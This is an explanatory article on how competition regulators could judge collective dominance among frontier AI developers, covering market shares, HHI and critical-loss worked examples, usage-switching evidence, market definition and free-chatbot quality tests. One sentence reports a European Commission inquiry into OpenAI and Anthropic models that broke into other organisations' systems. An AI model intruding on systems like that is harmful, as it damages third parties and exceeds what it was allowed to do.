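# How regulators identify collective dominance among frontier AI developers

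## What it means for several AI developers to dominate together

In competition law, two or more independent firms are collectively dominant when they together hold the power of a dominant firm and act on their market as one. The European courts developed this concept in cases about liner shipping, platinum mining and package holidays. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and officials in Europe and the United States have worried publicly about how much of the technology those companies control. Whether they are collectively dominant is a narrower and harder question, because a large combined market share is not enough to establish it.

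Most of the vocabulary comes from European Union law, where Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The fullest recent account of how to apply the article is the *Guidelines on the application of Article 102*, which the European Commission adopted on 3 September 2026. The Commission enforces the article alongside national authorities. National courts may use the guidelines but need not follow them.

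### The developers and the layers they depend on

A frontier developer is a firm that trains AI models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China also train large general-purpose models.

The number of developers offering language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental body that does economic research for its mostly wealthy member countries. Eight developers had reached what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier, up from two about three years earlier. A model is on that frontier if no model of the same quality costs less. A cheap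 model of middling quality can therefore qualify alongside the most capable one, so the eight are not a count of frontier developers.

Economists usually describe the AI industry as a stack of layers, and the OECD uses five:

- **Chips.** Training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors. Designing and making them means high fixed costs and long development times, and buyers who have written their software for one maker's chips find it expensive to move.
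- **Cloud.** Cloud companies put the chips into data centres and rent them out. Chips and data centres together make up what people in the field call compute.
- **Data.** Developers train on text, images and other material. Some of it is open to everyone and some comes through exclusive deals.
- **Foundation models.** These are the large general models that frontier developers train and that other products build on.
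- **Applications.** Chatbots, coding assistants and business software bring the models to users.

Skilled researchers are a further scarce input, and developers and chip designers alike need them.

One company may work in several layers of the AI industry. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business, trains Gemini and puts it into its search engine, while OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their compute from others. Concentration also differs between layers. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the main kind of AI chip, in 2023. The leading model, by contrast, has changed every few months. A regulator that calls a few AI firms dominant therefore has to say which layer it means, and usually which product within that layer.

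### Dominance and abuse

Competition law applies to undertakings. An undertaking is any entity that carries on an economic activity, whatever its legal form, so a non-profit organisation that sells access to a model is one. A parent company and the subsidiaries it controls normally count as a single undertaking. Google's cloud business and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, both belong to the holding company Alphabet, so an authority would treat them as one undertaking rather than two that dominate together.

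A firm is dominant when it has enough economic strength to behave, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. This wording goes back to *United Brands*, a 1978 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Roughly, a dominant firm can raise its price or lower its quality without losing so much business that the change is unprofitable. Market power comes in degrees, but the European Commission treats dominance in a given market at a given time as a yes-or-no matter.

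Under the guidelines, a firm can be dominant even if it faces some competition or has made losses for a period. An AI developer that spends more on training than it earns therefore cannot rely on those losses alone to show that it is not dominant.

A firm may lawfully win an entire market by making the best product, but it may not abuse its dominance. Abuse takes two main forms. Exclusionary abuse keeps rivals out by means other than a better offer, such as selling below cost to drive them away or paying customers not to use them. Exploitative abuse harms customers directly through excessive prices or unfair terms. If a dominant model developer cut off a software company from its model because the two had begun to compete in coding assistants, an authority might well investigate. There would be no case if the software company lost its customers because the developer's own assistant was better.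 The authority need not prove that the firm intended to distort competition, and the firm can escape liability by showing that its conduct was objectively necessary or brought benefits that outweigh the harm.

In EU practice, a market share of 50 percent or more, held for a sustained period, is in itself evidence that a single firm is dominant, barring exceptional circumstances. The Court of Justice established this in *AKZO* in 1991. A firm with a share below 40 percent is generally unlikely to be dominant. Between 40 and 50 percent, the number and strength of its rivals matter more.

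Neither threshold is rigid. The European Commission accepts that a firm with a market share below 40 percent can be dominant if customers depend on it or its competitors face serious capacity limits. A competing AI developer that could not get enough chips to serve more users would seem to face such a limit. A firm with a share above 50 percent can rebut the presumption that it is dominant. The European Commission's *The Use of Structural Presumptions in Antitrust* (2024), a note for an OECD meeting, lists low barriers to entry, strong buyers and fast-growing rivals as grounds for doing so.

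The guidelines also caution that in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, a high market share may not last long enough to mean much. The market for AI models looks like one of these. But the Commission also names AI when it discusses barriers to entry, because large, high-quality datasets and the computing power to analyse them are crucial for new entrants. Both points can apply to the same developer, with the first weakening the case for dominance and the second strengthening it.

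### Combined share and HHI in an invented market

Regulators use two simple measures of market concentration. A hypothetical market of fourteen firms can illustrate both. Firm A has 34 percent of the market, B has 22, C has 14 and D has 11. The other ten firms have 1.9 percent each.

The combined share, or concentration ratio, is the sum of the shares of the largest k firms:

CRk = s1 + s2 + … + sk

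where s1 is the largest share, s2 the next largest, and so on. In the invented market CR2 is 34 + 22 = 56, CR3 is 70 and CR4 is 81.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, takes in every firm. It is the sum of all the squared shares:

HHI = s1² + s2² + … + sn²

where n is the number of firms in the market. It runs from near 0, for a market of countless tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly (100 squared).

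| Firm | Invented share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 1,156 |
| B | 22 | 484 |
| C | 14 | 196 |
| D | 11 | 121 |
| Ten small firms | 1.9 each, 19 in all | 3.61 each, 36.1 in all |
| Whole market | 100 | about 1,993 |

Squaring market shares gives big firms extra weight. Firm A has about a third of the invented market but contributes more than half of the index, while the ten small firms together have almost a fifth of the market and contribute less than 2 percent. A market of equal firms has an HHI of 10,000 divided by the number of firms, so the invented market's HHI of 1,993 is about the same as that of a market with five equal firms.

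The HHI can change while CR3 stays the same. If the top three firms keep a combined share of 70 percent but split it 24, 23 and 23, the HHI falls to about 1,791. If they split it 48, 11 and 11, the HHI rises to about 2,703. The even split has the lowest HHI, but it may be the most worrying for a regulator concerned about joint conduct, because the European Commission lists similar market shares among the factors that make it easier for firms to coordinate without an agreement. The HHI is better at detecting the danger of one large firm.

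Authorities rely on the HHI mainly when they review mergers. If C and D in the invented market merged, the index would rise by 308 (twice 14 times 11) to about 2,301. Under the merger guidelines that the European Commission described in 2024, it was unlikely to object to a merger that left the index between 1,000 and 2,000 and raised it by less than 250. This merger would have exceeded both limits. But the Commission treated the HHI as a first indicator, which created no presumption either way.

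### Four situations that are easy to confuse

People use "dominate" loosely, and the same set of shares can go with quite different legal situations.

A **cartel** is an agreement between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Article 101 of the same treaty prohibits cartels almost regardless of the firms' size. Suppose five of the ten small firms in the invented market, with a combined share of 9.5 percent, agree on a price. The European Commission generally presumes that agreements between competitors with a combined share below 10 percent have no appreciable effect on competition, but its 2024 note explains that this presumption does not cover price-fixing.

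A **single dominant firm** holds a dominant position on its own. Firm A's 34 percent share is probably too small for that. If A bought B, the merged firm would have 56 percent, and the *AKZO* presumption of dominance would apply once it had held that share for some time.

**Collective dominance** would arise if, say, A, B and C remained separate companies but acted as a single entity towards everyone else. Links such as joint ventures, shared directors or cooperation agreements might bring this about, but it can also happen without them. For example, each company might decide not to cut its prices because it can see the others' prices and knows they would immediately match the cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. An authority could treat A, B and C as collectively dominant if D, the small firms and the customers were too weak to disrupt the arrangement. The three could still compete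 in some respects, and an abuse by one of them could be enough for a case.

In mere **concentration**, A, B and C have the same 70 percent but compete for it. Every few months one releases a better model or cuts its price and takes customers from the others. The OECD describes something close to this among language models, where its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Falling prices do not prove that competition is healthy, since costs may have fallen even faster, and the OECD also calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few sellers account for most of it. But a regulator trying to show that these firms act as one would have to explain why they keep undercutting each other.

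People confuse concentration with collective dominance in policy documents as well as in conversation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, told the European Commission that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about two thirds of the cloud market. Its *Competition in Generative AI* calls this "collective dominance" and attributes it to the cost of building data centres. That cost may well explain why there are only three large providers, but it does not show that the three behave as one, which the legal term requires.

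### What authorities have said and done

*Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* is the best-known official statement of concern. It was signed on 23 July 2024 by the heads of four competition authorities: Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission, Sarah Cardell of the UK Competition and Markets Authority, Jonathan Kanter of the US Department of Justice and Lina Khan of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The statement describes three risks. A small number of companies might control the key inputs, which it lists as specialised chips, compute, data and technical expertise. Large digital firms might extend their existing power into AI. Partnerships and investments between firms might let the large ones absorb or steer their challengers.

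The statement had no legal force, and each authority kept its own powers and judgment. The signatories worried about a "small number of companies", but they did not claim that these companies acted together, and they did not use the term collective dominance. They mentioned collusion only in passing, noting that pricing algorithms might make it easier in markets where firms use AI.

As of early December 2026, no competition authority is known to have found frontier developers collectively dominant. The public cases concern single firms or single deals. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes a reported FTC investigation of the chip designer Arm and a Department of Justice inquiry into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. According to Investor.bg's *Антимонополните органи на ЕС проучват „цялата“ AI дейност на Big Tech*, Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition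 commissioner, told a Berlin conference in March 2026 that her staff were studying the whole AI chain, but the open case at the time was about one company, Meta, and its treatment of rival chatbots on WhatsApp.

Two other inquiries involve several frontier developers at once, but neither requires anyone to work out a market share. In 2026 the FTC began investigating AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over potential harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). That October, the European Commission sent the same two companies questions about models that had broken into other organisations' systems. It did so under the EU's AI Act, which is safety legislation, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

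The lack of a collective dominance finding is weak evidence that the developers compete. The European Commission acknowledges that it and others have rarely enforced Article 102 against firms in any industry whose collective dominance rests on tacit coordination. It adds that algorithms may lead to more such findings, since software can help firms monitor each other and tacitly coordinate in markets that used to be too complicated for that.

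### The order of the decision

An authority bringing a case under Article 102 would first define the relevant market, the set of products and places that constrain one another closely enough to assess together, so that it could calculate market shares. It would then have to show that the firms act as one on that market. It could give their combined share full weight only after showing this. The European Commission treats a collective share above 50 percent, in the absence of evidence to the contrary, as an indication that the group can behave independently of everyone else. The authority would also consider how hard it is for new firms to enter and whether large customers can push back. If it found the group dominant, it would still have to identify an abuse and hear the firms' justification for it. Statutes in some countries reverse part of this sequence. They presume dominance when the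 combined share is high enough, and the firms must prove that they compete.

The first step, defining the market, can decide the result of the later steps. Suppose the authority in the invented market had counted only paid models, and a court then ruled that free models, which none of the fourteen firms supplies, belong in the same market and account for half of all use. Every firm's share would halve, so A, B and C would together have 35 percent instead of 70, although nothing about the three firms had changed.

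## Deciding which AI models compete in the same market

Competition authorities usually draw the boundary of a market with the hypothetical monopolist test, which US officials introduced in their 1982 merger guidelines and European authorities also use. The authority starts with a small set of products and imagines that a single firm controls them all. If that firm could profitably raise their price by a small, lasting amount, usually 5 to 10 percent, products outside the set do little to limit its prices, and the set is a relevant market. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many customers would leave, the authority adds the closest substitute and repeats the test.

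The test requires a price, so among AI products it is easiest to apply to paid access to a model through an application programming interface (API). A software company's program sends text to the developer's model and receives text back, and the company pays for both by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. For free chatbots, authorities can consider a hypothetical drop in quality instead of a price rise.

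### Running the test on paid API access

Suppose an authority begins with the best models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell through their APIs. It would go through these steps:

1. It imagines one company selling all three. A customer who leaves Claude for Gemini no longer costs this company much, because it sells both.
2. It raises all three prices by 5 percent, for good, and leaves every other price where it is.
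3. It estimates how much business the company would lose. Some customers would move to cheaper models, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Others would send fewer tokens or go back to doing the work without AI.
4. It sets the profit lost on that business against the extra profit on the business that remains.
5. If the company comes out behind, the authority adds the likeliest destination, perhaps the same developers' mid-priced models, and begins again with the larger set.

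Under its 2024 notice on market definition, the European Commission does not have to apply the test numerically. It can use the test to organise other evidence, such as internal documents and customers' answers to questionnaires. Economists for either side often try a calculation anyway, and the standard one is short.

Call the price rise t and the profit margin m, both as fractions of the original price. The margin is the price minus the cost of serving one more token, divided by the price. Before the rise, the company makes m on every dollar of sales. Afterwards it makes t + m on what used to be a dollar of sales, but only on the fraction 1 − L that it keeps. It breaks even when (t + m)(1 − L) = m, and solving for L gives the critical loss:

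L = t / (t + m)

With a price increase (t) of 5 percent and a profit margin (m) of 60 percent, the break-even loss of sales (L) is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7 percent. The increase raises profit only if the company loses a smaller share of its sales than that. Suppose a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $4 to serve. A company selling 1,000 of these batches makes $6,000. At $10.50 it makes $6.50 a batch and needs to sell about 923 batches to make the same $6,000, so it breaks even if it loses about 77.

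| Margin | Critical loss, 5% rise | Critical loss, 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| 60% | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 5.9% | 11.1% |

When calculating the margin, regulators subtract the cost of running chips but not the cost of training the model, which the developer has already paid whether or not a customer leaves. If a developer is short of chips, it can sell a departing customer's capacity to someone else, so it loses less profit and the true critical loss is higher than the formula gives.

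A high margin makes the critical loss small, so firms under investigation often argue that the market must be wide, since losing even a few customers would make a price rise unprofitable. Economists usually reply that a profit-maximising firm can keep a 60 percent margin only if its customers are fairly reluctant to leave. In theory, a 5 percent rise by that firm alone would lose it 5/60, or about 8.3 percent, of its sales, slightly more than the critical loss. The hypothetical monopolist would recover some of those lost sales through the other models it owns, and it needs to recover only about 7.7 percent of them for the rise to be profitable. If even a modest share of the customers leaving one of the three developers went to the other two, the three would pass the test together. This reasoning holds only if developers set prices to maximise current profit, which firms spending heavily to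 win users may not do.

### What usage data show about switching

The best public evidence on how customers move between models comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses daily usage figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers reach hundreds of models through one API, and firm-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service for July 2023 to June 2025. Its most direct evidence on substitution comes from case studies of six successful launches on OpenRouter. For each launch, it plots usage of the new model and the five most popular existing models for 20 days before and after.

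When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Usage later shifted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet in much the same way. Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, both fast and cheap, seem to have added new usage without greatly reducing usage of other models.

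On this evidence, the closest substitute for a Claude model is another Claude model, which suggests that the markets are very narrow. But 20 days is a short time to test the effect of a lasting price rise, and customers switched models a great deal over longer periods. The ten models used most on OpenRouter in December 2025 had around 60 percent of its usage that month, up from about 30 percent in September and none in February, before any of them had been released. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year. However, customers were mostly moving to better models, which doesn't show how readily they would switch over price.

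Azure's customers look more settled. Each month, more than half of the firms used a single model, and most of the firms that used several still put over 90 percent of their usage on one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation by firms that rely on one model. A firm may rely on one model because it is stuck with it, or only because it sees no reason to leave at current prices. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, found old and new versions in use at the same time, which suggests that some customers are slow to switch. The study covers a single period, so it cannot show how long they take.

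In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University's business school, Lisk (2026) directly estimated how usage responded to price over 27 weeks to February 2026. Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products, such as one developer's flagship tier, and fitted a demand model in which customers could switch more easily within the open-weight group, or within the proprietary group, than between the two. A 10 percent price rise for one product raised usage of another in the same group by about 1.3 percent, and of a product in the other group by less than 0.1 percent. Lisk chose the split between open-weight and proprietary models in advance, so the results do not show whether a split between frontier and cheaper models would fit just as well.

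Prices and usage on OpenRouter support Lisk's split between open-weight and closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost roughly 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Even so, open-weight models mostly had well under half of the usage. Customers who pass up a discount that large seem unlikely to switch to open-weight models if closed models' prices rise by 5 percent.

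The estimates of customers' overall sensitivity to price are harder to believe. Lisk found that a 1 percent price rise for one product cut its usage by about 0.78 percent. If that is right, a 5 percent rise would lose about 4 percent of sales, which is less than the critical loss, so a single developer's flagship tier would be a market of its own. But a developer could then raise its price and take in more money while serving fewer tokens, and it is odd that developers have not already done so. They may be holding prices down to win users, or the estimate may be too low. The estimate rose to 1.10 percent when Lisk changed one assumption about the size of the whole market. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that models costing 10 percent less had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage, but it compared different models, and better models tend to cost more.

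Demirer and colleagues' figure of 1.11 percent is easy to misuse in a case because it measures how customers move between companies hosting the same open-weight model, with quality held constant, not how they move between rival models.

The OpenRouter figures cover only a small part of the industry. Revenue on the platform was a little over $200,000 a day in April 2025, according to *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis. That is about $73 million a year, around 1 percent of the $8.4 billion that businesses were spending on model APIs by mid-2025, as estimated by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service built to make switching between models easy, so they probably switch more than most.

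### Which price is the current price

An authority running the test starts from the current price, which for AI models could be measured in at least three ways. The price of a named model rarely changes, because developers usually keep the launch price until they release a successor. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models changed price in only 1.8 percent of weekly observations. The average price customers paid for input tokens also stayed close to $1 per million during 2025. But the lowest price for a fixed level of quality fell sharply, and a model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years.

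*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) fits decay curves to 62 price records from 2020 to 2026. The price of cheap models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-priced models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed no clear trend. The fits are loose, explaining 19 percent of the variation for cheap models and 31 percent for mid-priced ones. If the estimate for cheap models is roughly right, their prices fall by about 5 percent a month, which is about the size of the whole price rise in the test.

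If competition would have cut a price by 40 percent over the next year, a monopolist could make customers pay far more than they would have by leaving the price unchanged. It therefore makes sense to compare the monopolist's price with the price that competition would have produced, and US merger guidelines have allowed this where officials can predict price changes with some confidence. For AI models, each side's economist would bring a different forecast, and the forecasts could easily differ by more than the 5 percent price rise commonly used to define markets.

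Developers also charge separately for input, output and, in some models, the hidden reasoning the model does before answering. The typical output price is about three times the input price. A new version that reasons at greater length can make a task more expensive even if the posted price per token stays the same. Ideally, an authority would measure the cost of finished tasks, which OpenRouter's token counts do not show.

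The result also depends on whether the current price is competitive. If firms already charge monopoly prices, their customers are already close to leaving, so a further 5 percent rise is unprofitable and the authority defines the market too widely. Lawyers call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 US Supreme Court case about the wrapping material. The opposite mistake could happen in AI if developers sell below cost to attract users, because a 5 percent rise would then look profitable and the authority would define the market too narrowly. Du notes that in early 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for its reasoning model R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1, and concludes that OpenAI's premium reflected market power. It may have, but DeepSeek could also have had lower costs or accepted losses, and we can't tell which from the prices alone.

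### Where the boundaries might fall

The choice that matters most for frontier developers is whether regulators treat their best models as a separate market. If regulators do, a handful of firms will, almost by definition, have nearly all of it. If the market includes every language model, it has many more developers. By December 2025 OpenRouter had listed models from 85 creators, of which 75 made open-weight models and 10 made closed ones. The wider market would reduce the frontier developers' combined share less than those numbers suggest, because Google, OpenAI and others also sell cheap models that people use heavily.

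The usage data give some support to defining the market more widely. Most tokens on OpenRouter go to models well below the best available, and translation customers in particular use weak ones. A frontier developer that raised its price for translation would lose the work to cheaper models, while a customer with a difficult programming task might have no adequate alternative. Authorities sometimes treat such products as one market if they form a chain, where the top model competes with the middle one and the middle one with the cheapest. To do so they need evidence that price pressure passes along the chain.

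API access and chatbots look like separate markets from the customer's side. A company that has built a model into its accounting software cannot replace it with a chat window, and most chatbot subscribers could not use an API. The boundary is weaker on the supply side, because a developer that offers one can technically offer the other fairly quickly, though winning chatbot users takes longer. The market definition would also change how the firms rank. OpenAI is strongest in chatbots, while Anthropic and Google would have larger shares of an API market if OpenRouter is representative.

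Consumers and businesses can form separate markets even when they use the same model, if the seller can charge them different prices and neither group can resell to the other. Du points out that buyers cannot store or resell tokens, which makes separate pricing easier. An authority that counted only business customers would leave out most of ChatGPT's very large user base. OpenAI's share would probably fall and Anthropic's rise, since Anthropic depends more on companies and programmers.

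Markets for specialist tasks would be narrower still. Demirer and colleagues calculated an HHI for each type of task on OpenRouter and got values near 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, all well above the figure for the platform as a whole. They do not regard these categories as antitrust markets. One reason for caution is that developers generally charge the same price per token for translation as for programming. A hypothetical monopolist could not raise the price to programmers alone unless it sold them a separate product, such as a coding assistant with its own subscription or a model built for coding like Grok Code Fast 1.

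If a regulator put chatbots and search engines in one market for answering people's questions, OpenAI's share would shrink and Google's would grow, because Google is the largest search company as well as a frontier developer. The frontier developers' combined share might therefore hardly change, even though widening a market usually lowers the combined share of the firms being examined.

Regulators also define the market geographically. Developers serve API customers in many countries from the same data centres and mostly charge the same price in dollars everywhere, which suggests a worldwide market. However, OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and many Western governments and companies avoid Chinese suppliers on security grounds. A worldwide market would include the Chinese developers' large home business and so reduce the American firms' combined share. A European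 or American market would still include some Chinese models, since Western companies can host them and DeepSeek's models reached about 20 percent of OpenRouter's usage at their peak in 2025.

### How parties and courts have drawn the line

Judges have rarely had to define an AI market. The most developed treatment came in the US government's search case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search services. He identified that market from practical signs, such as the distinct way people use general search engines, and did not require a calculated price test.

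Chatbots had become central to the argument by the time Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025. He found that millions of people were asking chatbots some of the questions they would once have typed into a search engine, but that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines. He still extended his ban on exclusive distribution deals to Google's Gemini app, because chatbots might become the rivals that search had lacked. A remedy can therefore cover a product that is not yet part of the market. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed in February.

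Elon Musk's companies X and xAI chose a narrower AI market when they sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025. They alleged that the two companies had protected their positions, Apple's in smartphones and OpenAI's in generative AI chatbots, by making ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone. MacTech's *Federal judge blocks Elon Musk's ridiculous lawsuit against Apple* (2026) quotes passages of the complaint that also name "super apps" that run on chatbots as products the deal had held back. ChatGPT has a larger share of a chatbot market, which includes xAI's Grok but excludes search engines and API access, than it would have of a wider market.

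Apple left the case on 14 September 2026 (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*), but the claims against OpenAI continue. OpenAI has asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that its iPhone deal is not exclusive. The plaintiffs replied in October that a jury should decide both whether the deal was exclusive and how much of the market it closed off (Koenig, 2026, *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*). To answer the second question, jurors need to know what the market contains, so they may have to decide whether search engines or other AI products belong in it. The trial is set for 15 March 2027 (Infobae, 2026, *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk*), and the judge expects it to last no more than three or four days.

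Musk's separate lawsuit against OpenAI in California has produced no ruling that helps decide which AI models compete in the same market. He added antitrust claims in November 2024, but the trial was about OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and closed the case, and Musk said he would appeal.

### The objection to narrow AI markets

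In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) told Japan's competition authority that regulators risk defining AI markets too narrowly, because AI products also compete with things that are not AI. The centre is a research organisation that is often sceptical of antitrust intervention. Language models compete with human translators, writers and customer service staff, and AI systems for analysing data compete with ordinary statistical methods and human analysts. Many products also combine AI with conventional software and human checking. An authority that counted only AI models would miss these rivals and find market power that does not exist. Manne and colleagues add that breakthroughs can change market shares quickly, and that authorities know too little about such young markets to intervene early without making harmful mistakes.

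Regulators can largely decide which products share a market by using the hypothetical monopolist test, which depends on whether customers would switch between them over a small price rise. Products that do the same job can therefore belong to different markets. Translation customers on OpenRouter paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. A human translator charging one cent a word would charge $7,500 for the same amount of text. A 5 percent rise would add less than a cent to the $0.17. Output tokens cost more, but not nearly enough to send anyone back to human translators.

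The objection is stronger where an AI company charges close to the cost of the labour it replaces. If a firm sells automated customer service by the resolved call for only slightly less than a call centre charges, a 5 percent price rise could well send customers back to human staff. An authority would then have to include call centres in that market, even if it left human workers out of the market for the underlying models.

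Manne and colleagues are also right that AI is many products. But this weakens their case for wider markets, because dividing AI by task tends to produce markets with fewer important firms, as the OpenRouter figures for translation and programming suggest. Their point about unstable shares, which also appears in the European Commission's guidelines, doesn't affect whether a translator or a search engine belongs in the same market as a language model.

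## Free, open and unreleased models

Most users of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI, the assistant Meta builds into WhatsApp, pay nothing. The hypothetical monopolist test does not work for these users, because raising a price of zero by 5 percent keeps it at zero and gives them no reason to leave.

An authority could imagine a first charge of $1 a month, but that is not a small change from free. Users would have to enter payment details and decide whether the chatbot is worth paying for. People also seem to treat free things differently from cheap ones. In a 2007 experiment, Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely offered people a good truffle for 15 cents or an ordinary chocolate for 1 cent, and 73 percent of buyers chose the truffle. When they cut both prices by a cent, making the ordinary chocolate free, 69 percent chose it. A first charge would probably drive away many chatbot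 users who would have put up with a slightly worse product, so the authority would draw the market too widely.

Paid chatbot plans have a price, but testing them leads to the same problem. If one firm owned every $20 subscription and raised the price to $21, some subscribers would switch to the free version. The authority would then have to add free chatbots to the set of products it is testing, and in the next round it would again have no price to raise.

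### Testing quality and effort instead of price

For free products, authorities usually replace the price-increase test with a quality-decrease test, often abbreviated SSNDQ. The authority imagines that one firm controls a set of free products and makes them all slightly worse, permanently. If the firm would profit because the worse products cost less to supply and few users would leave, the set is a relevant market. A chatbot company could lower quality by answering with a smaller model or by using less computation for each reply.

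Another approach is to keep the product the same and imagine a small, lasting increase in what users give up to get it. John Newman, a US law professor, proposed a version of this in 2015. Chatbot users may hand over personal data, look at advertising, wait for replies at busy times and ration their questions to stay within a usage limit. The authority could, for example, imagine 5 percent more advertising or replies that take 10 percent longer.

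The approaches overlap because a slow chatbot is a worse product and also takes more of users' time. An authority can count waiting time and advertising, but data is much harder to measure, partly because users often don't know how much they are giving away. When the Italian Competition Authority (2025) began investigating Meta in July 2025, its staff could not establish from Meta's published terms whether people's questions to Meta AI on WhatsApp were used to train the model. One message in the app said they were not, while other pages offered a form for objecting to this use.

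Collecting more data from users can also improve the product. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in April 2025 that people can easily switch between assistants that know nothing about them, but that this would change as assistants remembered past conversations. An authority that considered how users would respond to a small rise in data collection might find that some became more attached to the chatbot, which would not show whether they had good alternatives.

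### A free chatbot with a smaller daily limit

Usage limits look like the easiest thing to test, because they are already numbers. Suppose one firm owns every free chatbot, each with a limit of 40 messages a day, and cuts the limit by a tenth to 36. Take 1,000 of its users:

| Invented group | People | Messages each per day, limit 40 | Messages each per day, limit 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 800 | 10 | 10 |
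| Frequent users | 150 | 38 | 36 |
| Heavy users | 50 | 40 | 36 |
| All messages | | 15,700 | 15,200 |

If nobody leaves, the 10 percent cut lowers total use by only about 3 percent, and 800 people don't notice it. But if 40 of the heavy users leave for something outside the set, perhaps a paid coding tool, the firm loses 4 percent of its users and more than 12 percent of its messages.

Whether the cut is profitable depends on how much income the firm expected from the users who left. Suppose each message costs half a cent to serve. The firm now handles 1,940 fewer messages a day, which saves $291 over a 30-day month. If it expected each heavy user to bring in $5 a month through later subscriptions and advertising, it has given up $200, so the cut is profitable and free chatbots are a market. If it expected $10, it has given up $400, and the authority must widen the set. The cut stops being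 profitable at about $7.28 per user, and the expected income is the firm's own guess. If the authority ignores future income, every departing user saves the firm money, so any single free chatbot passes the test as a market of its own.

A more basic weakness of the example is that quality has no agreed unit. A tenth fewer messages is not necessarily a tenth less quality, since one message may be a one-line question and another may come with a 100-page document. The firm could have saved the same $291 by giving slower replies, shorter answers or a weaker model after the twentieth message, and each change would have driven away different people.

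The smaller usage limit also affects users less evenly than a price rise usually would. A 5 percent price rise affects everyone who pays, while the smaller limit affects a fifth of users, who are the most likely to have looked at alternatives. An authority could conclude that heavy users are a separate market, but it would need to show that the firm could treat them differently, which a firm that sets usage limits can do.

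### How courts and authorities have handled free products

In 2014, China's Supreme People's Court considered whether the market for a free service can be defined by asking how users would respond to a charge. Qihoo, a maker of free security software, had sued Tencent, whose free messaging service QQ stopped working for about a day in November 2010 on computers that ran Qihoo's program. The lower court had defined a wide market, reasoning that users would leave QQ if Tencent charged even a small fee. The Supreme People's Court disagreed, holding that a charge would change the nature of a free service and bring in products that were not real substitutes. It preferred the quality-decrease test, applied by judgment rather than calculation because quality is hard to measure, and defined the market as instant messaging in mainland China.

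Qihoo lost even though Tencent had more than 80 percent of that market. The judges found that the messaging business was easy to enter and changed quickly, and that rivals such as Microsoft's MSN gained users as soon as Tencent imposed its restriction. The test for free products produced a narrow market and a very high share, but these were not enough to prove dominance.

The European Commission used the quality-decrease test in its 2018 *Google Android* decision. Google gives Android to phone makers free of charge. Apple does not license iOS, the iPhone's operating system, to anyone, so the Commission had to decide whether competition from iPhones still restrained Google. It considered what Android users would do if Android became slightly but permanently worse. It concluded that few would move to an iPhone because they were loyal to Android, switching meant learning a new system and replacing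 their apps, and iPhones cost more than many Android phones.

Google objected that the Commission had never specified how much worse Android was supposed to become. The EU's General Court rejected this objection in 2022. It held that the decline in quality had to be small, significant and lasting, but that the Commission did not have to set an exact amount. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's appeal and upheld a fine of around €4.1 billion (*Google Android*, 2026). An authority examining free chatbots in Europe can therefore use the test without settling on a unit of quality. But the firm under investigation then has little to check the authority's reasoning against.

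Under the Commission's 2024 notice on market definition, a product that is free to users can have a relevant market. Officials can use the quality-decrease test. They can also look at what the product does, what people use it for, how people have switched in the past and what stops them from switching, such as being unable to transfer their data or connect the new product to other services.

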